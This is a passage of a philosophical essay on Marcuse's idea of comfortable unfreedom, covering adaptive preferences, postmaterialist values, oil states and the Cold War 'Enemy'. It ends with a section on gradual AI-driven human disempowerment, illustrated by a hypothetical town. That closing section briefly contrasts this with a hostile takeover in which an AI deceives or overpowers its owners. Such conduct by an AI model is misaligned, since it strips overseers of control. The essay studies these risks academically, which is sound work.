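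Elster has two objections to the utilitarian view. The first is that if people adapted to everything, they would be satisfied with whatever a government did, so their satisfaction could not guide its choices. The second is that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he managed without them.

This helps Marcuse against MacIntyre. Elster's critic doesn't need to know what foxes truly need, only how this fox stopped wanting the grapes, and can check by lowering the branch to see whether he wants them again. But most of Marcuse's examples are of people persuaded to want things they can get, like the suburban driver influenced by an advertiser. Elster's theory does not cover the driver, because it is about people who talk themselves out of wanting what they cannot get.

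Elster's account does give good support to Marcuse's suspicion about people's indifference to power, because large political decisions are out of most people's reach. A man who has no influence over missile policy may sincerely come to find politics boring. His boredom would be an adaptive preference in Elster's sense, and his contentment would be no evidence that he is free. The account gives hardly any support to a suspicion about people's desire for their cars.

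The philosopher David Enoch (2020) draws a similar division on different grounds in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*. He considers a woman who goes hungry so that the men of her family can eat more than they need, and who wholeheartedly approves of doing so. Many theories of autonomy would have to call her preference autonomous, because no part of her objects to it. Enoch thinks this is plainly wrong. He proposes that a preference is less autonomous if an injustice to the person helped to cause it, even if she endorses it. The fox's preference is not less autonomous by this standard, since nobody wronged him. It would be if he had been entitled to the grapes and someone had moved them out of reach.

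Enoch adds a restriction that matters a great deal for Marcuse, which is that a preference caused by injustice is no less a person's own if the injustice is incidental to it. A man whose kidnapper locks him for years in a room with a piano may come to love playing it, and Enoch thinks that this love is no less the man's own. Much the same could be true of the hi-fi set in the split-level home. Even if Americans in 1964 had an unjustly small share in governing their country, the injustice did not obviously produce their taste for records, though it could well have produced their lack of interest in governing.

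Enoch also separates whether a preference has defective origins from who has the final say over what happens to the person who holds it, two issues that MacIntyre's question about right combines. A person can keep that final say even when her preference has defective origins, and overriding her would be a further attack on her autonomy. She may also make the preference her own later, perhaps by learning how she came to have it and endorsing it with that knowledge. A critic who accepts all this may tell people where their contentment came from, but has to let them decide what to do about it. The critic also has to prove the injustice first, without using the contentment as proof, which breaks the logical circle in Marcuse's argument.

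### Four neighbouring ideas

Marcuse's argument resembles earlier accounts of comfortable people who were not free. The oldest of these is Alexis de Tocqueville's. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he imagined a mild despotism in which a vast protective state looks after citizens who have withdrawn into private life. They elect their guardians and then go back to depending on them. He had earlier described European villagers who thought the policing of their street and the repair of their church were none of their business. His remedy was local self-government and many voluntary associations. An American mining town where one company owned the houses, and where everyone belonged to a lodge, a choir and a baseball team, would have had a fair amount of what he recommended. Marcuse would still have asked who decided whether the mine stayed open. Tocqueville did worry about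 the power of manufacturers, but he feared despotism by the state more.

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) comes closer, since the people in it love their servitude. Technicians grow them in bottles to fit their jobs, teach them slogans in their sleep and give them a drug called soma for bad moods. But the managers of Huxley's world understand how it works. Mustapha Mond, one of the ten World Controllers, has read the forbidden books he keeps in a safe and can explain why nobody else may read them. In the society Marcuse describes, anyone can buy such books, and the managers are caught up in the system along with everybody else. Marcuse also would not have sided with Huxley's rebel, the Savage, who claims the right to be unhappy, because Marcuse wanted people to suffer less and work much less.

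In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asks whether you would plug into a machine that gave you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank and believe that you were writing a great novel. Nozick expects most people to refuse, and concludes that we care about more than how life feels from the inside. Marcuse would agree, but the problem with the machine is that what you experience isn't real. The driver in Marcuse's book has a real car, and may well know who designed it to wear out. A person whose beliefs are all true can still have no say, and someone who freely chose the tank and could leave it on schedule might be deluded without being dominated. Felipe De Brigard later asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Many preferred to stay. People's answers seem to depend partly on which life they think they already have, which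 is a reason not to rely too heavily on anyone's satisfaction with their present life.

The closest parallel is Philip Pettit's example of the kindly master. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in your life at will. A slave with a good-natured master may go for years without a harsh word, but is still unfree because the master could change his mind at any time. This verdict doesn't depend on what the slave wants or why. Pettit can say the same of the tenants with the helpful landlord, and of citizens whose government could start a nuclear war without consulting them. His account could therefore explain most of the unfreedom that worried Marcuse without appealing to false needs.

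### The case that only Marcuse's account detects

To see what the idea of false needs adds, we have to imagine a society without anything the other writers object to. The citizens of a small country vote on all the large questions, including defence, and can dismiss any official. They have plenty of clubs. No firm lies to them, nobody drugs them, and they know how their economy works. They work forty-five hours a week, though the country could live decently on twenty-five, because they want larger houses and newer cars. They learned to want these as children, from neighbours who already wanted them. The firms keep releasing new models because any firm that stopped would go bankrupt. A law for a shorter week would pass if people favoured it, but nobody proposes one.

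Pettit would find no master in this country, and Tocqueville would find active citizens. Elster's theory does not apply, since nobody has given up on something out of reach, and neither does Enoch's, which requires an injustice, because nobody has committed one. Only Marcuse would call these people unfree. Their aims come from what the productive system needs to sell, and he would say that they have no power to change the system if changing it never occurs to them.

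He may be right, but the country would look the same if its people simply liked big houses. To tell the difference, someone would have to let a random group of them work twenty-five hours a week, with the lower income, for a few years, and then ask whether they wanted to go back. In a milder experiment in 2022, 61 British employers with about 2,900 staff tried a shorter working week, and afterwards 15 per cent of the employees said that no amount of money would get them back to five days. People do seem to revise how much they value time once they have some. But these employers had volunteered, and they kept pay the same, so their staff didn't have to choose between time and goods, which is the choice Marcuse's claim is about.

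So Marcuse's argument depends entirely on his theory of needs in the case where that theory has the least evidence. In the other cases there is a landlord, a company or a war cabinet to point to, and his argument needs only its first premise.

### Whether comfort weakens the demand for self-government

If comfort lowers the use-value of freedom, we would expect people to care less about governing themselves as they get richer. Liberals have tended to predict the opposite. In a 1976 essay, David Kettler contrasts Marcuse with the political theorist John Chapman, who, according to Kettler, held that modern civilisation produces the rational and independent people whom free institutions require.

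Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel supplied the largest body of evidence for the liberal side, in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005). Inglehart had started by assuming that people care most about whatever is in short supply, and that they keep through life much of the outlook they formed while growing up. Children who grow up hungry or under bombardment should therefore still worry about prices and order in old age, while those who grow up secure should take these for granted and want other things. In his surveys, people chose two national goals from a list of four. He classed maintaining order and fighting rising prices as materialist choices, and giving people more say in important government decisions and protecting free speech as postmaterialist ones.

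In six West European countries around 1970, pure materialists outnumbered pure postmaterialists by more than ten to one among the oldest people, but the two groups were about equal among the youngest adults. The young people, who had grown up in the affluence Marcuse was describing, were the ones who asked for more say. Inglehart and Welzel later found the same pattern between countries. In surveys of about 80 societies, people in richer societies placed much more weight on "self-expression values", and these societies were also more democratic.

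This is a strong reply to Marcuse, though not as strong as it looks. The index of self-expression values includes trust in other people, tolerance of homosexuality, readiness to sign a petition and how happy people say they are. Marcuse would hardly accept reported happiness as a sign that people want to be free. The items about having more say are much more relevant, but people can choose one from a list without giving anything up.

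Those items have their own flaw. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt showed in 1991 that the four-goal question offers rising prices as the only economic worry. When unemployment replaced inflation as the main problem in the 1980s, people who were anxious about jobs had no suitable answer, and some chose "more say". Part of the apparent growth in the demand for self-government therefore reflected anxiety about jobs.

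Other critics doubt that the values produce democracy. Sirianne Dahlum and Carl Henrik Knutsen (2017) found no solid evidence that they do after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for gaps in the data. Democracy may produce the values instead, since people who have had a say get used to it. This is a serious problem for Inglehart and Welzel, but it does little to support Marcuse. His argument requires that prosperity weaken the demand, and Dahlum and Knutsen question only whether the demand has any effect.

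The argument has continued over later surveys. In 2016 Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk reported that about seven in ten Americans born before the Second World War rated the importance of living in a democracy ten out of ten, compared with only about three in ten of those born since 1980. Critics, including Welzel, replied that many of the young had chosen eight or nine, and that the averages were much closer together. In "Why the Future Is Democratic" (2021), Welzel argued that values favouring personal freedom were still rising in most of the world. Both findings could be true, since people can want more freedom in their own lives while feeling less attached to the institutions through which they would govern together, and Marcuse would have expected something like that combination.

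In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of 24 countries, a median of 74 per cent thought elected officials did not care what people like them thought, and a median of 70 per cent liked the idea of citizens voting directly on major national issues. Marcuse would not have expected these complaints. Many of these countries are rich, and their citizens seem to notice that they lack control. But they may value control less than they say, and few of them are doing much to get it.

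The best evidence for Marcuse comes from oil states, which he did not study. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil wealth tended to make them less democratic. One of his explanations closely resembles the use-value argument. A government that lives on oil can tax its people lightly and spend freely on them, which gives them less reason to demand an account of what it does. Ross also found signs that such governments spend more on their security forces, so people may be quiet partly out of fear. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian.

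If Ross is right, it matters how people come by their comfort. In the societies that Inglehart and Welzel studied, growing richer usually also meant more schooling, more skilled work and more practice in making decisions. A government that gets its wealth from oil can provide comfort without asking much of the people who receive it. Marcuse's description of goods "handed down" by the administration fits an oil state rather well, but not the America of 1964, where the administration still depended on the people it supplied to make the goods, pay the taxes and serve in the army.

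## System competition and the permanent Enemy

Marcuse uses "the Enemy" to mean a permanent outside threat that holds a society together. In 1964 the American and Soviet governments each had to give people a reason to pay taxes and serve in the army, and each could point to the other. System competition, the rivalry between the two blocs in arms, output and living standards, kept the Enemy in place. In *The Closing of the Political Universe*, the second chapter of *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse argues that this rivalry helped rulers on both sides prevent change at home.

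### From the threat to the pay packet

Marcuse starts with the threat of international communism, which leads the big American parties to agree on foreign policy. Their agreement then spreads to domestic policy, and their programmes become hard to tell apart. Employers and unions put aside part of their old quarrel. With public support, the government pays for weapons, making them provides jobs, and the wages buy houses and cars. People who live well under this arrangement see little reason to oppose it. He thinks the unity has a material basis, because "mobilization against the enemy works as a mighty stimulus of production and employment".

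The step from unity to weapons needs explaining, since the government could create just as many jobs by having shoes made for the poor. Mattick (1972), a critic of Marcuse, gives a reason in *One Dimensional Man In Class Society*. A government that wants to prop up a market economy has to buy things that private firms do not sell to the public. Free shoes would take customers away from shoe shops, but missiles do not compete with anything the shops sell. Roads and schools also meet this condition, and the threat helped to justify spending on them too. Congress named the motorways it funded in 1956 the National System of Interstate and Defense Highways, and in 1958 it set up student loans under the National Defense Education Act.

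Those titles illustrate Marcuse's claim that the new society combines the welfare state and the warfare state. He expected business to accept, slowly and reluctantly, much more public spending, comprehensive social security and perhaps some nationalisation, because these would keep the population content. A machinist at a missile plant might depend on both states, earning his wages from a defence contract and expecting a pension from Social Security.

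Neither growing productivity nor the high standard of living depends on the outside threat, Marcuse writes, but "their use for the containment of social change and perpetuation of servitude does". Better machines would have made Americans richer even without the Soviet Union, and they might then have demanded a much shorter working week or a say in what their factories made. The Enemy gave everyone a reason to put off such demands, because a country in danger cannot safely slacken.

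The denial is consistent with the "mighty stimulus" only if arms orders speeded up a prosperity that could have occurred without them. Marcuse adds that the size of the defence sector matters less than the fact that "the society as a whole becomes a defense society". This claim is more interesting than one about military budgets but harder to check, because there is no agreed measure of how far a whole society has organised itself around a threat.

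Marcuse also says that the Enemy is not identical with actual communism or actual capitalism, and is on both sides "the real spectre of liberation". He seems to mean that rulers in each bloc most feared people taking charge of their own lives, and that they fought this danger while claiming to fight the other bloc. Hungary in 1956 fits this claim well. Workers there elected councils to run the factories, and the councils did not want to return them to private owners. The Soviet government sent in tanks and said it was saving socialism from a counter-revolution that the West had encouraged. But the claim is too strong as a general statement, since a West Berliner who feared the Soviet army was not afraid of liberation.

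### The Soviet half

Marcuse had already worked out the Soviet half of the argument in *Soviet Marxism* (1958; Swedish edition *Sovjetmarxismen*, 1984). Marx had expected socialists to inherit the factories of a defeated capitalism, but the Bolsheviks had to build their own in a poor country while capitalism was still growing elsewhere. Marcuse thinks this explains more about the Soviet Union than its leaders' intentions do. Almost every change in Soviet doctrine, he says, responded to a change in the West, and the reverse was also true. To survive alongside the West, the Soviet state had to industrialise very quickly, which meant putting heavy industry before consumer goods for decades.

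The rivalry also helped Soviet leaders explain why their state was still growing. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, had written that the state would wither away under socialism, and Soviet citizens could see that theirs had not. Stalin answered that the state had to stay strong as long as capitalist countries surrounded it. Marcuse points out that the stronger the Soviet army and police became, the more closely the Western countries drew together, and the more truthfully Soviet leaders could say that they faced a united and hostile West. Meanwhile, people who wanted shorter working hours and more goods to buy had to wait.

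Marcuse does not accuse Soviet officials of inventing the danger to keep their jobs. They could not own the factories they ran, and their position depended on continued industrial growth, so they were not free to change course. After Stalin died in 1953, some leaders wanted to move investment from heavy industry to consumer goods. They lost, and Marcuse thinks the direction of Soviet development had largely decided the outcome beforehand.

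Marcuse is less convincing on Stalin's terror, which he says hostile coexistence "may explain". Mattick replies that "all capitalistic existence is hostile co-existence", and that the terror had a target inside the country, the millions of peasants whose small private farms might have revived capitalism. Marcuse gets some support from Stalin's 1931 speech to industrial managers, which said that the country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced ones and had to catch up in ten years or go under. Fear of invasion can explain this haste, but not everything Stalin did in its name. In 1937 and 1938 he had many of his best generals shot, which weakened the army, so the foreign threat looks more like a pretext there than his reason.

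### Poorer countries between the blocs

Marcuse doubted that former colonies, such as his examples of India and Egypt, would find a third way to industrialise, as some people hoped in the early 1960s. These countries had to get most of their capital from one bloc or the other, and many of their leaders believed that only rapid industrialisation would keep them independent of both. When the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, the Soviet Union helped pay for it instead. Egypt had changed its patron, but it still got an enormous dam under central control, and tens of thousands of Nubian villagers still had to leave their homes.

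Marcuse thought peasants with their own customs would resist machine production because it requires obedience to distant and impersonal powers. Governments in a hurry to industrialize would break that resistance, without the liberal institutions that had softened the process in Europe. He thought these countries would probably end up under a new form of colonial control or under a more or less terroristic regime that forced its own people to pay for the factories. He took one other possibility from the French agronomist René Dumont. After a revolution and land reform, people might improve their traditional farming gradually and at their own pace. But the two blocs would have to leave them alone, and Marcuse saw no sign that they would.

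South Korea and Taiwan developed roughly as Marcuse feared, industrialising under dictatorships with American support. But by the end of the 1980s both were becoming democracies, which nothing in his account predicts. India, one of his own examples, industrialised while holding competitive elections, except during an emergency in the 1970s, after which voters voted out the government at the first opportunity.

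### How this differs from an ordinary arms race

In an ordinary arms race, governments buy missiles to keep up with their rivals, just as Veblen's firms bought typewriters to keep up with theirs. Marcuse's claim is different, as some invented numbers illustrate.

Two rulers each decide whether to arm. If both hold back, each scores 3. If both arm, each scores 1, because they have spent a great deal and are no safer. If only one arms, that ruler scores 4 and the other scores 0. Now suppose arming also unites the country behind its ruler, which adds 3 to the score of each ruler who arms.

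| One ruler's choice | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Arm, in an ordinary arms race | 4 | 1 |
| Arm, with 3 added for unity at home | 7 | 4 |

In the ordinary arms race, each ruler does better by arming whatever the rival does, so both arm and get 1 each. Both would rather hold back and get 3 each, but they don't trust each other. A treaty with good inspectors can solve this problem, because each ruler then knows that the rival will hold back only as long as he does, which leaves him a choice between 3 and 1.

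Once unity at home is worth 3, mutual arming is worth 4 to each ruler and the treaty still only 3. Inspectors no longer help, because both rulers would turn the treaty down even if they trusted each other completely. Their citizens gain nothing from having obedient neighbours, so for them mutual arming may still be worth 1 and mutual restraint 3. Marcuse has something like this in mind when he writes that "the deterrent also serves to deter efforts to eliminate the need for the deterrent".

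Mutual arming beats the treaty only if the unity bonus is worth more than 2, and Marcuse offers no way to tell whether it is. A ruler who arms alone may also not get the full bonus, since it is hard to keep people frightened of a country that has disarmed. If arming alone brings no bonus, arming yields 4 whatever the rival does, and the ruler loses nothing when the rival arms too. A treaty can become attractive again if the burden of arming grows or the public stops rallying. Either could happen on one side before the other.

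### When rivals have to deliver

Marcuse saw that the rivalry might also work against the rulers. A bloc that wants to win has to use every technical advance it can and show its people that they live better than the other side's. In the Soviet case this would mean more education, shorter working hours and more goods, and people who had all of these might no longer see why officials should run their lives. The question, he says, is whether the officials could stop development while people still needed them, not whether they would willingly give up their privileges. With a rival advancing they might not dare to stop, since the pressure to compete "may prove stronger than the resistance of the vested bureaucracies".

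Marcuse thought the West was under a similar pressure, partly because the Soviet Union might automate its factories faster. Each system would discover what it was capable of by meeting the other's challenge. But he ends the chapter with both systems distorting these capabilities beyond recognition to maintain domination.

American history gives the hopeful side of this more support than Marcuse does. In 1952 the US Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to rule against segregated schools, arguing in part that racial discrimination supplied Soviet propagandists with material. The rivalry gave the government another reason to grant what black Americans were already demanding. The student loans of 1958 helped to fill the universities, where many protests against the Vietnam War began ten years later. But officials could also use the Enemy against the people who had gained from the rivalry.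 The FBI justified tapping Martin Luther King's telephone by pointing to an adviser's alleged communist ties. The rivalry seems to have strengthened demands that made the country look better abroad and weakened any that opponents could call communist, and King's demand for an end to segregation fit both descriptions.

### Mattick's objections

Mattick thinks Marcuse greatly overstates the Enemy's economic role, because competition for profit makes firms introduce better machines whether or not a hostile bloc exists. This objection counts against statements Marcuse made outside the chapter. Mattick quotes him calling coexistence the "driving power" behind the growth of production, and saying that communism had become "the doctor by the sick-bed of capitalism". In the chapter, Marcuse is more careful and says that productivity does not depend on the threat, so the objection does not apply there.

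The second objection, which comes from Mattick, is that the prosperity cannot last. When a government orders a missile, the manufacturer pays its workers and books a profit. But the government cannot sell the missile to anyone, so the money has to come from taxes, or from loans that it repays out of later taxes. The private economy therefore pays for the government's orders. These orders keep people at work without adding to the machinery from which firms earn profits. As this unprofitable production grows, the profitable part of the economy has to raise its productivity faster and faster to support it, and Mattick is sure that one day it will fail to do so. Then the workers will stop being content. He says they need not be starving to rebel, because people who are used to living well feel every loss more keenly.

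Mattick's argument works well against a military budget that keeps growing faster than the economy, but it is weaker against one that stays level or shrinks as a share of output, because a growing economy can sustain that indefinitely. The rest of the argument depends on Marx's theory that the rate of profit must eventually fall. Mattick admits that this theory can't be used to predict when the crisis will come, and that it might arrive "even much later". This makes his prediction as hard to refute as Marcuse's claim about containment.

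Mattick's book was nonetheless well timed. From 1973 the long boom in the rich countries gave way to high inflation and rising unemployment at the same time. Marcuse's account of a system that could control its depressions did not allow for this. Mattick had expected hard times to revive the workers' opposition, but many British and American workers helped elect Margaret Thatcher in 1979 and Ronald Reagan in 1980. Both leaders spent more on arms and tried to restrain the welfare state.

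Mattick also has a simpler explanation of why Western rulers feared communism. Each country that nationalised its economy closed part of the world to private investors. On this view, the rulers knew they were defending their property, and their fear can be explained without Marcuse's spectre of liberation. This is the better explanation of why they opposed communism abroad, but Marcuse asks why so many people with no investments to lose agreed with them.

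### Rivalry and convergence

This argument is easy to confuse with the convergence thesis, a fashionable idea at the time that the communist and Western systems were becoming alike. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen argued in 1961 that communist planners were learning to use prices while Western governments were learning to plan, so the two systems might meet in the middle. Many people found this reassuring, since similar countries would presumably have less to fight about.

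Marcuse accepts part of the convergence thesis. In 1958 he thought that both blocs' reliance on large-scale mechanised industry would probably matter more in the long run than many of their most obvious differences. But he also insists on a difference that the thesis tends to blur. Private profit still regulated the Western economies, while the Soviet rulers, he says, did not own the means of production, so people could in principle replace them without changing the basis of the economy. His argument about the Enemy requires only that each set of rulers can use the other, not that the systems become alike.

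The two ideas lead to different expectations. If convergence makes for peace, countries with similar institutions should get on. China and the Soviet Union both had nationalised industry and a single ruling party, but in 1969 their soldiers were killing each other on the Ussuri River. Tinbergen's hopeful readers would find this harder to explain than Marcuse would, since Mao's government made considerable use of the Soviet threat in domestic politics. But the fighting could also be explained by a general tendency of big neighbouring states to quarrel.

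### The treaties and the Soviet collapse

Arms control is one way to test the reasoning behind the invented numbers, because rulers who profit from the Enemy should avoid treaties that would take it away. The early agreements look much as Marcuse would have expected, since they made the arms race more predictable without stopping it. In 1972 the two sides limited missile launchers and missile defences, but not the number of warheads each missile could carry, and both added thousands of warheads over the following years.

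The later treaties do not fit this account. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let inspectors into each other's bases. A 1991 treaty cut their long-range weapons. The American stockpile, which had peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, was below 4,000 by the early 2020s. New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range weapons of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026, so the appeal of such agreements can evidently fade again. But for some years rulers on both sides wanted the assurance that inspections could provide about the other side's weapons.

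The American public had not simply rallied, either. In 1982, during a tense period of the Cold War, nine states voted on whether the United States and the Soviet Union should freeze their nuclear arsenals, and the proposal won in eight. Fear of the Soviet Union should have discouraged dissent, but many voters were more afraid of the weapons.

Arming had become a very heavy burden for the Soviet Union. Growth had slowed in the 1970s, and the military took a far larger share of a much smaller economy than in the United States. Gorbachev responded much as Marcuse had recommended thirty years earlier. In *Soviet Marxism*, Marcuse wrote that Soviet leaders could break the deadlock only if their country stopped threatening the West and turned its industry to serving its own citizens. He also saw that this would weaken Western unity. Georgy Arbatov, who advised Gorbachev on American affairs, liked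 to tell Americans that his country was about to do something terrible to them by depriving them of an enemy.

Marcuse was wrong about the Soviet Union's future. He thought that if it served its people, it would make socialism attractive and revive the class struggle in the West, but it broke up in 1991. In *One-Dimensional Man* he also projected that Soviet living standards would keep rising and tie people more firmly to their rulers, but shortages did much to turn people against them. He thought the Soviet people could change their government and keep the nationalised economy, but within a few years of the breakup Russia sold or gave away most of its state industry, often to former officials and managers.

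Mattick's prediction was little better. He wrote that no state-run economy would move back toward private enterprise. He considered the possibility that Russian managers and the government would together restore production for private profit, which is fairly close to what happened, but he thought it hardly probable.

This history supports Marcuse's counter-tendency fairly well. The competition forced Soviet leaders into reforms they could not contain, and it overcame the resistance of a bureaucracy that had strong reasons to prevent them. But Marcuse had hoped that such a failure of control would let people govern their own work, and in Russia it mostly transferred their workplaces to new owners.

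### America after the Enemy

The Soviet collapse also allows a test of his exact claim, because it removed the Enemy but left American prosperity intact. According to federal accounts, national defence took about 9 per cent of US output in 1960 and about 3 per cent in both 2000 and 2025. Because the economy had grown so much, defence spending in 2025 was still roughly twice its 1960 level after inflation. Social spending rose as a share of output. Social Security cost about 2 per cent of output in 1960, and together with Medicare and Medicaid, the public health programmes created in 1965, it now costs about 10 per cent. The welfare state could evidently grow while the warfare state took a smaller share.

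The first half of the claim holds up. Between 1986 and 2000, defence spending fell from about 6 per cent of output to 3, and unemployment fell from 7 per cent to 4. Productivity and comfort did not depend on the threat. This counts against the idea that arms production is an indispensable stimulus, and against Mattick's prediction as far as it concerned arms, though he would have pointed out that government spending as a whole stayed high.

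The evidence fits the second half much less well. If rulers needed the Enemy to use prosperity against change, the 1990s should have been a good time to demand change. No foreign power threatened the United States on anything like the old scale, and the attacks of September 2001 had not yet happened. Americans were richer than ever. Yet no large movement demanded a shorter working week or control of industry. The two main parties moved closer together on economic policy, and in 1996 a Democratic president signed a law that ended the federal guarantee of cash help to poor families. The 1999 protests in Seattle against the World Trade Organization were memorable partly because so little else like them happened.

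Most Americans did not organise their lives around Iraq, which weakens the possible defence of Marcuse that the government found new enemies. The Soviet collapse more plausibly discouraged people by removing the only large alternative to capitalism, however bad. If so, they stopped asking for something different because they no longer believed in it. That would still be one-dimensional thinking in Marcuse's sense, but it would not require an Enemy.

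The evidence from the earlier decades is mixed. Around 1950 the fear of communism did much of what Marcuse describes. The Congress of Industrial Organizations, one of the two main American union federations, expelled eleven of its own unions as communist-led, and lost some of the labour movement's most radical organisers with them. But in 1968, when defence again took about 9 per cent of output and half a million American troops were fighting communists in Vietnam, the country was more bitterly divided than at any time since the Depression. Many of the young men the government was asking to risk their lives fighting the Enemy questioned why they should.

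## Comfortable disempowerment by AI

In 1968 the American government could not ignore the young men who refused to fight in Vietnam, because it needed soldiers. Institutions have usually needed work, taxes or obedience from ordinary people, and this has given people some influence over them even without elections. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could gradually reduce that influence until none was left. This could happen without anyone seizing power or any AI system turning against its owners.

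### The argument from need

Their argument has four main premises:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because they need people's work, money and cooperation.
2. AI reduces that need, because it can do more and more of the work and thinking that institutions used to get from people.
3. As the need shrinks, institutions have less reason to serve people, and voting, striking and choosing what to buy also lose some of their force.
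4. The economy, culture and the state influence one another, so a loss of influence over one makes it harder to correct the others.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens to them. They think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

The first premise is about incentives. Labour receives about 60 per cent of US output, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of it, so firms need people both as workers and as customers. States need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order. Even harmful ideologies need followers, and those that ruin their followers tend to run out of them, which has limited the damage they do. But an ideology that AI systems wrote and passed on to one another could survive without human followers.

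Pensioners do little paid work, and governments still court them because they vote. But pensioners live in states that depend on everybody else's work, so their case does not show what votes are worth on their own. Oil states, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, are a better test because their rulers need their citizens less. The evidence on oil states is divided, though, since Ross's results conflict with those of Haber and Menaldo. The premise is plausible, but nobody knows how much influence people would keep if they had only their votes.

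The second and third premises rest on competition, which also led Veblen's firms to buy typewriters. A company that has a person check every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defences may fear falling behind one that has automated them.

The fourth premise is a reason to doubt that one institution will rescue another. Suppose AI takes over most paid work, and the government taxes the AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can still buy things, but they now depend on the government for their living, while the government no longer depends on taxes from their work. In the paper's terms, this shifts the burden of keeping the economy aligned with people's interests onto the state, which now has less reason to carry it.

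### A town that delegates

In a hypothetical town, the council buys an AI system to plan road repairs. Workers fill potholes sooner, and nobody misses the old method. The next year the system starts drafting decisions on building permits. A planning officer reads each draft and at first changes one in ten. Two years later she changes one in two hundred, because the drafts are good and she has four times as many to read. When her colleague retires, the council leaves the post empty because it expects the system to do that work soon. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". People stop training for a job before a machine can do it, and so come to need the machine.

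Then the council asks for a draft budget, and councillors choose among the three versions they get. The contractor that runs the system gives every resident a free assistant, which explains what the council is doing, passes on complaints and suggests things to ask for. The furniture factory that employed a third of the town closes, and a data centre with forty staff ends up paying most of the local taxes. Nine residents in ten say they are satisfied with how the council runs the town. Turnout at council elections falls from 45 per cent to 20.

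Some residents learn that the budget includes selling a playing field, and they ask the council to keep it. The councillors sympathise, but they sell the field. The sale balances a budget of 4,000 linked items that nobody in the town hall can rework, and under the contract, a budget outside the contractor's plan would cost more than the field is worth.

Comfortable disempowerment is gradual disempowerment that the people affected find agreeable or do not notice. The residents had lost control of the budget some years before the sale, but this became clear only in the dispute over the field. If they had voted to hand over the budget for four years, with a workable way to take it back, they would have delegated it while keeping control. Their approval at each step is not enough to tell whether they delegated the budget or lost control of it.

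The town's system did what the council asked at every stage. In a hostile takeover, by contrast, an AI system pursues an aim its owners oppose and deceives or overpowers them. Making every AI system obey its owner would therefore have prevented a takeover but not the loss of the field.

Disempowerment also differs from losing a skill. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) do not count a person as disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. Similarly, the town's staff could forget how to schedule road repairs and the town would stay in control, as long as it could replace the contractor. The planning officer, by contrast, might still know how to write a budget but be unable to do so because of the contract. Losing a skill matters most when people need that skill to check or replace the system.

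Comfortable disempowerment is harder to distinguish from Marcuse's pleasant unfreedom, since both leave people content. The apparatus he described still needed people to work, buy and serve, and much of his book is about how it kept them willing. This gave them a power that they did not want to use. The town's residents are losing that power because the council now depends on the data centre for its income. Disempowerment also implies that people once had more influence, which anyone who alleges it has to show, whereas Marcuse could call people unfree even if they had never had any influence.

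Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for something close to the comfortable case. People stay well off or grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, and their growing wealth may hide the loss. They compare the cultural side of this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose artists are producing remarkable work and reaching more people than before, though these peoples have little influence over the states they live in. They also describe an absolute form, in which people cannot afford necessities. It is a separate question whether people would stay comfortable once the economy no longer needed them.

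### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in such scenarios behave like onlookers. New technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička expects AI to divide societies into people whose living depends on it and those who have lost work or independence to it, and thinks the conflict could change or reverse AI's course. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths, whereas Kulveit and colleagues foresee a loss that is "global and permanent".

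Jedlička's claim that feedback in these scenarios only makes matters worse is not quite fair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider how states, markets and culture might check one another, and give reasons for thinking the checks could backfire. But they say little about strikes, parties and movements, beyond suggesting that a state with enough AI could head off unrest.

Jedlička's example of the 2023 American screenwriters' strike suggests that resistance works when employers still need the people resisting. The writers went on strike partly over AI, and they won limits on how studios could use it because the studios still needed scripts and had nobody else to write them. The Luddites had much less to withhold once the new machines were running, and Jedlička concedes that their direct effect was often short-lived. Successful strikes therefore give some comfort about the present, but less about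 a time when employers can do without the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people's influence depends on being needed, people who want to keep control should resist early.

People also need a grievance before they resist. Jedlička draws on the theory of reactance, which holds that people push back when they feel that someone is taking a freedom away. The furniture workers in the town would feel this and might well organise. The residents who liked the road repairs and quick permits would not feel it, at least until the field came up for sale. Jedlička's objection is therefore stronger against gradual disempowerment in general than against the comfortable kind. It still suggests that the comfortable kind will be less common, since most large changes hurt somebody who can complain.

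### Loyal advisers

Another objection is that even if people delegate nearly everything to AI, they would not lose control. Suppose every resident had an AI adviser that acted in that resident's interests. It could read all 4,000 items in the budget overnight, warn the resident about the field and find the neighbours who would object. People at the top would have even more reason to ask for advice. A minister or shareholder who wants to keep power is unlikely to adopt an arrangement that a competent adviser says will take it away. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing "AI delegates" that could argue for people's interests and keep up with the competition.

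But the contractor would have advisers too, and could pay for better ones. A resident who sues a large company today will probably face better lawyers than her own, but the difference is limited because all the lawyers are human. If the quality of an adviser depends on how much computing power its client can buy, the difference could be far greater. The contractor's advisers would also be following a single plan, which would be harder for 20,000 advisers who each serve a different resident. And a council that consulted everybody before each decision might lose the next employer to a town that decided faster.

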